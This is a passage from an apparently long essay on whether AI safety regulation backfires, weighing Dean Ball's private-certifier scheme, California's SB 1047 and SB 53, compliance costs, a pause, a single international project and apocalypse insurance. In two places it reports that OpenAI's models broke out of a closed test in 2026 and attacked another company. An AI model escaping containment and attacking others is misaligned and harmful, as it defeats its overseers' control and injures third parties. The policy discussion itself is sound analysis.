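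One reader objected that political pressure could also weaken regulation, since AI companies have lobbyists too and might get the division to do nothing. Ball thought this quite likely because the companies would be paying for its staff. The same agency could then be too hard on tutoring and too soft on weapons, which is worse than either failure alone. Another reader supported SB 1047 even though he already expected capture. He thought some lost innovation was worth accepting for protection against catastrophe, and Ball admitted that he had little to say to someone who accepted that trade-off.

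A looser version of Ball's argument was common among the bill's opponents. Scott Aaronson wrote *In Support of SB 1047* as he returned to academic computer science after two years at OpenAI. The only explanation he could find for technology investors' fierce opposition to a bill that did so little was that they expected people worried about catastrophe to win one concession and then go on to kill the industry. Aaronson noted that this would be an argument against any AI regulation. He is right, and because the argument applies equally to a filing requirement and a total ban, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

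This reply only partly answers Ball's version, because he explains what makes the slope slippery. The agency he describes has permanent staff, a single subject, a vague standard to enforce and some power to widen its own reach. A legislature can leave those features out, and Wiener removed several of them in August 2024. According to Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and had developers send their statements of compliance to the state's attorney general. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that a board within an existing agency would replace the division and handle safety guidance and audits. Anthropic (2024), which had objected to the division, wrote that the amendments had also substantially narrowed enforcement before any harm occurs, though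 it still had concerns about the audits.

Opponents were not satisfied, and the blog From the New World called the division "eliminated in name only". An attorney general does face elections and take calls from the unions. But he has plenty of other work and doesn't need to invent a mission, the need that leads to everything else in Ball's story. Ball seems to have agreed. He told a reader that narrow interventions were best left to the attorney general or other law enforcement, and in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, also on Hyperdimensional, he supported reporting requirements for frontier models. His hypothetical remains a strong argument against a standing agency with a vague mandate, but a weak one against a reporting duty that the legislature spells out in the law.

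### Compliance costs and new competitors

In the spring of 2026, the White House was reportedly considering a formal approval process for new AI models like the one for drugs. Anthropic had just withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the idea in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). Like Peltzman on drug companies, he argues that established developers can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a startup can. Licensing also makes companies standardise their products to fit the licence, so those that remain have fewer ways to compete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman was sincere, but he says the request surprised economists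 less than it did most people.

The large developers certainly have a motive, because they face heavy competition and would like fewer rivals. According to the R Street Institute, the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind.

How high the barrier is depends on the rule. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety testing in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million, and supposed that a large developer would spend $25 million on similar tests. He guessed that training OpenAI's next major model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about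 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity mattered more than the direct cost of testing, and suggested a total of 1 per cent.

For a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, the same 25 million would add a quarter, so Lyons is right that a fixed cost is harder on smaller companies. But a newcomer that cannot raise 25 million for testing could not raise 25 billion for training either. Wilson (2024) makes this point in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, blaming the industry's concentration on things like training costs rather than on safety tests. Legislators can also exempt smaller companies, as SB 1047 did with its 100-million-dollar threshold. The burden is then greatest for a company just above the threshold. A small company may also have to pay lawyers to prove that it falls below the threshold, as one of Aaronson's readers complained.

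Rohit Krishnan disputes Alexander's 1 per cent figure in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He writes that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, or 2.5 per cent, yet slows the company by far more than that. Alexander replied in the comments that his figure already included delay. Krishnan accepted it as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said that friction also limits how fast a company can move, an effect that no percentage of its budget captures and that neither of them has measured.

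The compliance burdens that critics cite can look small relative to the size of the companies concerned. From the New World reports a calculation that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, which is less than seven months' work for one employee. That would be a serious burden for a startup with ten people but hardly noticeable at a company training frontier models. Alexander contrasts the frontier safety bills with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to carry out yearly impact assessments. The entry-barrier argument is far stronger against a law like Colorado's, because it covers organisations with no compliance department.

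These arguments concern the economic costs of safety rules. A rule that keeps out competitors raises prices and slows innovation, but it doesn't obviously make a catastrophe more likely, and a smaller number of developers might race each other less. Lyons comes closer to arguing that safety rules would increase risk when he says that official certification gives at most "a false sense of security". Customers who trust a certificate may take fewer precautions. But he concedes that certification can reduce some risks, and he gives no reason to think that the lost caution would outweigh that reduction.

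Lyons would rather let companies police themselves, with lawsuits as a check. He points out that, without a government order, Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences. That is a success for self-policing, but nothing in Anthropic's restraint obliges the next company that builds a model with the same abilities to act the same way.

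### Safety researchers doing paperwork

The clearest claim that regulation will backfire comes from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, posted on LessWrong in July 2023, consists of four very short stories. The blogger does not expect all of them to happen, but thinks more than one of their patterns will appear if heavy regulation passes.

In one story, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company and fears that its new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. But the regulator is holding up the release because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. This breaks equity rules that everyone knows are out of date. Alice has already spent two months looking for the dangerous abilities without success, and her manager orders her to fix the face recognition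 and do nothing else, or lose her job.

In another story, a regulator that rations computing power keeps approving large AI companies and defence contractors, which know how to fill in its forms, and refusing a small group that wants to study how models work internally. The other two stories involve much harsher laws. An American ban sends AI research to countries that care less about safety, and a licensing law destroys freely available models and leaves three companies running the economy.

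In Alice's story, the rule increases the risk because it takes people away from reducing it. Whether this happens depends on how much safety work a company was already doing. Suppose a rule moves 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers to compliance work that is half as useful. The company now gets the equivalent of 85 researchers' work, and would have to hire another 30 people for compliance to get back to where it started. But if the same rule forces a careless company with only 5 safety researchers to hire 30 people for compliance, that company goes from 5 researchers' work to the equivalent of 20, which makes it safer. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from careless developers could accept Alice's story as realistic and still want the rule.

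Aircraft engineers also spend time on outdated requirements, and few people think flying would be safer without those requirements. But aircraft engineers broadly agree about what makes an aeroplane safe. In AI, 1a3orn observes, nearly every theorist has a different theory of safety, so a rule that prescribes a method is much more likely to prescribe the wrong one.

A rule can also lead companies to make the same mistake. One of Aaronson's readers, Neil, noticed that SB 1047 would let courts use a company's safety plan to judge whether it had behaved reasonably. A company's best defence after an accident would be that it had done what everyone else did, so all the companies would file much the same plan. If the plan had a flaw, they would all fail in the same way. This is a serious worry about any rule that treats common practice as the standard. But companies already copy each other's methods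 without a law, and public safety plans would at least let outsiders look for the shared flaw.

Another kind of backfire applies mainly to rules that require prior approval. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another LessWrong post from 2023, predicts that companies would present a new and more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. It compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. Developers have less reason to do this under a rule that makes them report what each model can do, since they have no approval to keep.

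These are all stories, and plausible ones are easy to tell on either side. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, instead built a mathematical model of how a safety rule can reduce safety. One company makes a general-purpose AI model, and a second, specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

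Suppose, for example, that revenue is 4 times the product's final level of safety, that the two companies split it equally, and that adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Each company then receives 2 for every unit of safety it adds, and it stops at 1 unit because adding more would cost more than it brings in. The final product has a safety level of 2, and each company receives 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

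Now the government requires only the specialist to reach a level of 1.8. The first company realises that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety and keeps all of the 3.6 it receives. The specialist has to add the whole 1.8 itself, at a cost of 3.24. This leaves it with 0.36, which is still better than giving up. The rule has therefore reduced safety from 2 to 1.8.

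The remedy in this model is a stronger rule that covers both companies. If the first company must reach 1.2 and the final product 2.4, each adds 1.2 at a cost of 1.44, receives 4.8 and keeps 3.36. The product is safer than with no rule, and both companies are richer. Neither would make the extra effort alone, because it would pay the whole cost and receive only half the benefit.

This result is awkward for critics who, like Ball, would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves, because the rule that backfires is a weak one that covers only the companies that adapt models for use. But the result applies only where the model's original developer would have invested in safety voluntarily. Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more. That assumption is reasonable for a medical chatbot but doubtful for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. If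 no company was spending money on preventing that kind of harm, a weak rule cannot reduce the spending.

### From bad rules in general to a particular rule

A reader signing as tlevin, who mentions his own libertarian past, told Tabarrok that the essay did not support its title. The essay argues that governments will regulate AI badly by default, while the title implies that campaigning for particular rules is harmful. tlevin wrote that to connect the two, Tabarrok would have to show that regulatory failures are more numerous than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol, or more relevant to AI. Yandle's favourite bad example, the scrubber requirement, came from the 1977 version of the same Clean Air Act, so a law can favour an industry in its details and still be worth having.

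A default expectation that political incentives will distort safety rules is useful to someone who hasn't read the bill. After reading it, they should adjust that estimate to the bill's provisions, because a short reporting duty and a licensing agency with wide discretion are not equally likely to be distorted.

Tabarrok answered that even a specific proposal has side effects, because campaigners spread fear and politicians use the fear for their own purposes. One of his examples is Altman's 2023 Senate appearance, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. His other example is the environmental movement, whose major legal victory, the National Environmental Policy Act, now delays wind and solar farms. Both warnings are fair, but they apply most to campaigns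 that simply demand more regulation. Tabarrok largely conceded this when a reader called Mjreard said that most safety advocates push for narrow rules.

Mjreard also argued that the choice is seldom between a rule and no rule. The people who persuaded Germany to invest in solar research in the early 2000s did not have to support its restrictions on nuclear power. A libertarian energy policy was not available, so they could only choose between Germany's bad policies with the solar research and the same policies without it. Likewise, unions, copyright holders and other interest groups will lobby for their own AI rules whether or not anyone lobbies for safety.

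Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a starker reply on LessWrong. He wrote that people who want AI safety rules know that regulation often misfires, but think a world without it is "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts arguments of this form. He thinks the measures that the most pessimistic people want might themselves cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe, though he could not say how likely that was. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it, but the comparison holds only if surgery improves the patient's chance of survival.

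Kokotajlo and Ngo were partly talking about different rules. Kokotajlo's largest proposal is to move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, and Ngo's fear of totalitarianism fully applies to it. Kokotajlo's smallest proposal is to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, and it is hard to see how that could lead to totalitarianism.

One version of the "worse alternative" reply is that small rules now could prevent bigger ones later. Alexander argues this, as did a reader of Hyperdimensional who agreed with Ball's account of the idle agency but still wanted a minimal rule. He thought that if California had none when a scandal came, politicians would panic and pass something broader. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, some of the bill's supporters warned the industry that it had turned down the best deal it would ever get.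 Astral Codex Ten summarises their message as a prediction that "anti-tech socialists" would design the next one.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to work out a framework for frontier models. SB 53 mainly required large developers to disclose their safety policies and report serious dangers, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It passed the state senate 37 to 0. The supporters' warning was therefore wrong, at least for the first year. Events have not given much support to the hope that a small rule will prevent a larger one either. SB 53 was already law when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and Newsom still ordered tougher rules afterwards, although he might have gone further without SB 53.

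## People who share the distrust of government and still want safety rules

Some people are as pessimistic as Tabarrok about how well governments will regulate AI, but they reject the conclusion economists usually draw from that pessimism and campaign for safety rules. Dean Ball and a few others think a legislature can write a rule so narrowly that officials and lobbyists have little to abuse. Daniel Kokotajlo and his allies think AI is dangerous enough that even a clumsy, expensive rule would be worth having. By their supporters' own standard, both groups' proposals have to work under the kind of government they expect.

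### What changed Ball's mind

Ball opposed California's SB 1047 from the evening its text appeared. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he recalls staying up that night to read the bill and write a post called "California's Effort to Strangle AI". The amendments of August 2024 did not change his mind. He thought supporters of such a large change to the status quo had to meet a high burden of proof and had not done so, and he doubted regulators would stop there.

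A year later Ball supported SB 53, a bill by the same senator. He explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, and it left out the liability for catastrophic harms that, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 1047 would have imposed on large companies. Ball had also come to an understanding with people who had worked on the earlier bill. And about a month after the 2024 amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman programming, or at least superhuman mathematics, was not far off.

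The new model didn't change Ball's distrust of officials, but it made him think the danger was closer, and that was enough to move him from opposing one frontier safety bill to supporting another. An economist who shares his view of government could make the same move. If she declined to because she thinks the danger is remote, she and Ball would be disagreeing about AI rather than government.

Ball's position did not change much, though. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was one of the bill's smarter ideas. He still wants governments to take only small steps for now. One example he gives to explain why is continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while it works. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous short-term memory, which would change little for regulators, or by letting the model rewrite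 itself constantly, which would create a new set of risks. A detailed law passed today would have to assume one or the other, and Ball fears that a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that a government that waits until the last moment may act too late, and that early rules give officials time to learn from their mistakes. Ball answered that he would bet his own money on his forecasts, but that 60 or 70 per cent confidence was not enough to justify imposing policies on other people. That standard is sensible for a rule that is hard to reverse, but it would be far too strict for a reporting requirement, and Ball doesn't apply it to one.

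He also pointed out that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, so the delay had done little harm. This is weak evidence, because a catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year would also be absent in 49 years out of 50.

### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out the kind of regulation he would accept. The paper begins with public choice. A single AI agency might serve the companies it regulates, but Ball worries at least as much that it would give the threatened professions in his story about the idle agency one place to go to slow the technology down. He also asks why people who dislike monopolies assume that regulation must have a single supplier. Congress might also underfund the agency, as it has the bureau that enforces controls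 on chip exports, even though both parties support those controls.

Ball doesn't want to leave the matter to the courts either. Only about half of the money paid out in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used its lines. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

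The analogy is incomplete because the owner of the spring cannot change the water, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for suspicious customers. Ball's own paper lists these among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He concludes that someone other than a jury should decide whether the developer has done them well enough.

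Under his scheme, a legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private certifiers. Each certifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers can choose a certifier or not join at all. The certifier inspects each developer that joins once a year, and as long as the developer keeps its certificate, nobody can sue it for injuries or losses that a customer causes by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection never covers damage done by a model that escapes from the developer's own computers. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke their licences, but it has no broad power to write rules.

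This deals well with the failure Ball fears most. A teachers' union that wanted to stop AI tutoring could not do so through the commission, which may consider only whether certifiers are competent to prevent physical injury and loss of property. A certifier that gave in to the union would lose customers to certifiers that did not.

But a certifier would also lose customers by being strict about bioweapons, because developers would shop around for the most lenient one. Ball's safeguard is that if a lax certifier overlooks faults at one company and a disaster follows, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every other company it certified loses its legal protection too. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

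The threat to revoke a certifier's licence may not be believable, because there are few frontier developers. If six of them shared three certifiers, each certifier would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. Revoking one licence would remove protection from a third of the leading companies, perhaps including one that had done nothing wrong. Those companies would lobby hard against it, and they are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise well. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct, so ordinary leniency would mostly go unpunished.

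LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects mainly to the conflict of interest in Ball's scheme and in similar bills, including one in Congress and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many of the organisations that might become certifiers are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

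Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many of them come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. These measures reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the developer still pays the certifier. A legislature could have the commission collect the fees and assign certifiers to developers. That would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, but it would also remove the competition that Ball relies on to keep certifiers cheap and inventive.

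### Getting there before the national security state

In the spring of 2026 Ball wrote a *New York Times* opinion article with Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration. They called for guardrails against catastrophic risk. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* reports that many of Ball's former allies, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, denounced him as a turncoat.

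In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on discrimination, misinformation and jobs, and any pause in development. He defends one exception, for rules to prevent catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. His reasons include that such catastrophes are very bad and that protecting people from attack is one of the main reasons for having a state. He also argues that markets give companies little reason to prevent these catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. His example is a 5-trillion-dollar cyberattack using a model from Anthropic, which he values at 800 billion dollars.

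Ball's last reason is that the government will get involved whatever libertarians want, because no national security agency will ignore software that works as a weapon. He expects these agencies to try to keep the best models for themselves and a few approved users, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia". He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will delay government involvement only briefly, and would do better to support a limited role for the state now, with private bodies standing between the agencies and the companies. He quotes a recent remark by Tyler Cowen, who in 2023 advised going ahead with AI development but now wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control over AI, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

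This is a public choice argument for regulation. It predicts how self-interested officials will behave when a powerful technology appears and concludes that some AI rules are inevitable. That makes it a much better reply to Tabarrok than the usual one, that the danger justifies trusting the government a little more. Its weak point is the assumption that private certifiers would restrain the agencies. An agency that believes a model could shut down the power grid may not be satisfied with a private company's certificate. In June 2026 the federal government began restricting model releases without waiting for a private certification system, so nobody has yet seen whether one would have restrained it.

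The third reason is also a problem for Ball's own scheme. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of enabling that attack, the company's expected loss would be at most 8 billion dollars, and Ball's certificate would remove even that. The public gains only if the certifier's inspections improve safety more than the fear of that loss did. His 2025 paper allows for a version in which full protection ends at a set level of damage, such as 500 million dollars. That version fits his later reasoning better, though it gives companies less reason to join.

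Ball's exception does not cover an AI system that itself turns on people. When a member of Congress asked him why in the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball answered that researchers had made more progress on getting AI to do what people intend than many had expected ten years earlier. He also thought that companies would insist on containing what their AI agents know. A chip factory, for instance, would not let its agents share data with a rival's agents. He believed that intelligence is very useful but not infinitely so. He admitted one plausible route to extinction, a pathogen designed by AI, and noted that defences against terrorists would help against that too.

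These are reasonable grounds for thinking the risk is smaller than Kokotajlo does, but the second is now weaker. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test and attacked another company, so a developer that wants to contain an agent cannot be sure of succeeding.

### The 2026 version, and Stout's objection

In late June 2026, Ball updated the plan in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. In the new version, the private bodies would audit whole companies. A government might license one body to cover the risk of cyberattacks, another to cover biological weapons, and a third to watch how companies use AI to build better AI. Certification might stay voluntary and be rewarded with legal protection or government contracts, or Congress might require it for the largest developers.

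Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had already argued, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, for inspecting companies instead of models. This guards against rules going out of date, a familiar government failure. A law that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power misses dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient, and a developer may alter its models every week. An auditor who examines the company can also look at models that it uses internally and never releases. The drawback is that a few named companies and a few auditors will deal with one another for years, which is how regulators often come to see things as the industry does.

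Ball concedes that at first the auditors would check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could then pass easily by promising little. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors would learn enough inside the companies to write common standards within a few years. But a member of Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that verification would be a "crash test" of the products, not an audit of whether a company had kept its word. A legislature would have to choose between the two approaches, because the crash test requires an outside standard, which Ball says does not exist yet.

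Ball reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made supportive comments about the plan. Fathom had hired him as a consultant before he published the 2025 paper, as Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* announced, and by June 2026 he was about to join OpenAI, which he disclosed. A reader had already complained that his modest rules would serve Anthropic by making freely downloadable models unviable. In Yandle's terms, the plan now has bootleggers, supporters who stand to profit from it, so its details deserve a close look, especially who pays the auditors and who is allowed to become one.

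Kristian Stout, who writes on the economics and law blog Truth on the Market, objects to the certifiers from the free-market side. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he argues that the plan would keep state oversight and add middlemen to it, because the certifiers would need government licences, access to company secrets, and the authority to demand information and suspend certificates. Like LawAI, he also objects that developers would pay the certifiers.

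The complaint about state power is weaker than it looks against the voluntary scheme of 2025. A certifier needs no legal power to demand documents from a company that has asked for a certificate, since it can refuse to issue one if the company withholds them. Once certification is compulsory, as Ball's later essay allows, refusing a certificate amounts to forbidding a company to operate. Stout is right that the certifiers would then be using the government's power to coerce.

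Stout's other objection is that certifiers would judge whole systems when the danger lies in a few particular abilities. He would rather monitor who gets access to those abilities, perhaps with identity checks like those at banks, punish specific kinds of misuse, and let defensive AI spread as widely as possible. He doesn't claim that this is obviously correct. One advantage is that it leaves most customers alone. But a developer has to test a model thoroughly to find its dangerous abilities, and somebody has to check that the developer did so honestly, so a certifier is still needed. Identity checks also do nothing about a model that anyone can download and run at home.

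Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes Ball's plan but sees a different limit. The plan suits AI that companies develop for an open market, but it fits poorly once governments treat AI as a security matter. Ball designed his private bodies to prevent that situation, so they have to be working before it arises.

### Waiting with a trained staff

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI offer a strategy that needs no certifiers. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently, in case that becomes necessary. They reject the idea that more safety always means slower progress, and look for measures that lower the risk with little harm to innovation. They place their strategy between two approaches they consider inadequate.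 One leaves AI to the market, which handles threats to national security or democracy poorly. The other is the precautionary principle, under which governments act decisively against a possible catastrophe before the science is settled.

The government failure they have in mind is incompetence. Hanson and Cochrane advise governments to learn first and regulate later, but a government that employs no experts learns very little while it waits. In the earlier example, a 10-billion-dollar rule would prevent a possible 1,000-billion-dollar disaster. Waiting had an expected cost of 5.5 billion dollars, less than the cost of the rule, if a real danger gave warning nine times in ten and the government always acted on it. If the government is so short of staff that it acts on only half of the warnings, the expected cost of waiting is nearly 28 billion. It would do better to adopt the rule at once,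 or to spend up to 22 billion dollars on becoming competent. The figures are invented, but they show why a government that waits should also build capacity. People who quote only the advice to wait leave out the capacity building, which turns the strategy into Cochrane's.

A government might begin by hiring people who can test models and by collecting reports of accidents. Officials would then watch for evidence that a particular danger is real, and the legislature would give them a rule to enforce only after they found it.

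An industry could capture this strategy without bribing or persuading any officials. AI companies would support the promise not to overregulate. By the time the evidence arrived, they would be larger and richer, with a strong incentive to argue that it was still not clear enough. As a result, a government might never use even an excellent option to regulate. A legislature could reduce this danger by specifying in advance what evidence would bring a rule into force.

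The opposite failure is also possible, because experts hired to wait for a danger have the same motive to find one as the bored officials in Ball's story. But officials who can only test and advise would do much less harm than those who can reopen a safety certificate.

### Reporting, a pause, and a single project

Many of the people most afraid of AI are libertarians by temperament and have complained for years about drug regulators and building permits. A 2023 post on LessWrong tried to explain why such people were advocating AI regulation. They can support it without having changed their minds about government. Regulators are good at slowing things down. This is how they do harm in most industries, but people who think AI companies are heading for a catastrophe want the delay because they think researchers need more time to prevent it.

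The argument is consistent, but it doesn't justify every bad regulation. A rule that makes hospitals fill in forms before they use AI slows hospitals but doesn't slow model training at the largest developers. Regulatory capture can also leave a rule too weak to slow anyone. Libertarians who make this argument therefore have to care how a law is written. The delay is also useful only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

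Kokotajlo's proposals range from public reporting to a single international project, and Ball agrees with him about the reporting. In an article they wrote together for *Time* in October 2024, they asked developers to disclose important new capabilities when they first appear inside the company, publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models are safe, and protect employees who report problems.

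Public reporting addresses both officials' lack of knowledge and the risk of regulatory capture, because the information goes to journalists, rivals and researchers instead of staying with one agency. A developer that finds an internal model can now do something dangerous must publish that finding within a set time. Outsiders then decide how worried to be, and officials only have to punish developers that report late or lie.

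Such a rule is more likely to weaken over time than to be captured outright. The company decides which abilities are important enough to report, and its lawyers will prefer wording vague enough to be true of every model it has built. After a few years, the company may be publishing long documents that contain no useful information. Ball suspects that developers already keep franker and more technical versions of their safety plans than the ones they publish. Requiring specific facts, such as the results of a named test on the most capable internal model, makes it harder to comply without revealing anything. Protecting whistleblowers helps more, because an employee who knows the real results can say that the published ones are misleading.

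Kokotajlo also argues that a pause is harder to capture than a set of detailed rules, and public choice theory gives this some support. Bootleggers profit from the details of a regulation, such as the scrubber requirement in the Clean Air Act, and a rule like "nobody may train a model larger than this" has few details. A pause also gives officials fewer day-to-day decisions to make, and outsiders can more easily notice an exemption.

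But even a short rule has to specify whom it covers, and that detail matters most. A government that agrees to a pause will want to exempt its armed forces. A developer could then sign a defence contract, keep training larger models under the exemption, and start selling them the day the pause ends, well ahead of any rival without such a contract. Military AI would also attract researchers and chips left idle by the pause. A pause with a military exemption would therefore produce much of what Tabarrok fears, and could easily be worse than no pause.

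Companies could also profit from a pause. If a government stops the construction of new data centres, the existing ones become more valuable, just as limits on imports raised the value of the quotas that American refiners already held. Their owners would then have good reason to ask for an extension. And if the pause ends only when officials are satisfied, everyone with an interest in the date will lobby them. Kokotajlo is probably right that a pause with a fixed end and no exemptions is harder to capture than a licensing code, but it is unclear whether any legislature would pass one in that form.

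His largest proposal, the single international project, is meant to prevent a failure of competition, in which every company and country cuts corners because the others might build powerful AI first. If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a very powerful system, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 23 per cent. A single slow-moving project could be twice as risky as any one of them, at 10 per cent, and the world would still be safer.

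The calculation leaves out what the people controlling the project might do if they kept control. A single project is the monopoly that Ball warns about, on the largest possible scale, and dissatisfied governments would have no alternative. Member countries would fight over where to build it, whose companies got the contracts and who could use the results. The host country's army would be the obvious candidate to seize it. In a 2025 paper, Ball also sees no path to global governance of AI while the United States and China are at odds.

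The case for a single project assumes that the danger of competition is high and the danger of concentrated power is fairly low. Kokotajlo's distrust of government should raise his estimate of the danger of concentrated power, so this is the hardest of his proposals to reconcile with that distrust.

### Apocalypse insurance

In November 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, described a remedy he thought a strict libertarian could accept. Libertarians believe that people may do as they like with their own property, but not that they may risk their neighbours' lives. Soares wrote that in a saner world AI companies would have to buy "apocalypse insurance", with premiums so high for reckless companies that they could not afford to continue. He did not expect any government to adopt the idea.

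In most industries, insurance already does something similar. If a hundred factories each have a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt them, they can all pay into a common fund that compensates the victims. The insurer charges dangerous factories more, and no official needs to decide how a factory should be run. LawAI's article recommends compulsory insurance instead of Ball's certifiers. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, while a lenient certifier loses at most its reputation and its licence.

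Insurance stops working for very large disasters, even ones far short of human extinction. One faulty model might cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, and their combined claims would exhaust insurers' funds. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers have begun writing AI exclusions into their policies. It proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop keeps insurance available but shifts the worst losses to taxpayers, which gives developers and insurers less reason to prevent them.

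Ordinary insurance against extinction would not discourage companies from taking risks, because no one would be left to make a claim. An insurer could promise any sum, knowing it would never have to pay, so competition would push premiums towards zero. For the price to change a company's behaviour, the company has to pay for the risk in advance, while there are still people to receive the money, and someone other than a commercial insurer has to set the amount.

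Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at 1 million dollars, far below the figure American agencies use. A developer whose next model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe 8 billion dollars. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would owe 800 billion, the entire value Ball gives for Anthropic. The government never has to ban a model or say how to build one. A developer keeps the savings if it finds a way to cut the risk, and stops if it can't.

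This approach depends on the risk of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure. Informed people disagree about it by a factor of thousands, and in this example a factor of a hundred separates an affordable fee from bankruptcy. Developers would spend heavily to get the official estimate lowered, and their opponents would try to have it raised. If the government keeps the premiums, it also comes to depend on them, and it earns most by setting the fee just low enough for the companies to go on taking the risk. Dividing the money among the public would remove that temptation, at least within one country, but a model that could kill everyone also endangers people in all the others.

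## How far economists disagree, and whether training explains it

Ball and Kokotajlo are as wary of government as Cochrane is, though neither is an economist. Many economists learned the same theory as Cochrane but do not share his wariness. Both facts count against the common explanation that people acquire the government-failure prior by studying economics.

### Economists who start from market failure

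Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI and wants systems that make workers more useful. In a post quoted by Axios (2026), he called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

Economists do not count a lost job as a market failure in itself, so this argument needs a reason why a company's most profitable choice would leave the country worse off. One possible reason is that wages can exceed the value of what workers would produce elsewhere. Suppose a company pays ten clerks a total of 500,000 dollars a year. Replacing them with an AI system that costs 450,000 would raise profits by 50,000, while another system that keeps the clerks would raise profits by 40,000, so the company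 replaces them. If the clerks then find only jobs in which they produce 400,000 dollars' worth of work, the country has spent 450,000 on AI to free up labour worth 400,000, and is 50,000 worse off. It would have been 40,000 better off if the company had chosen the other system.

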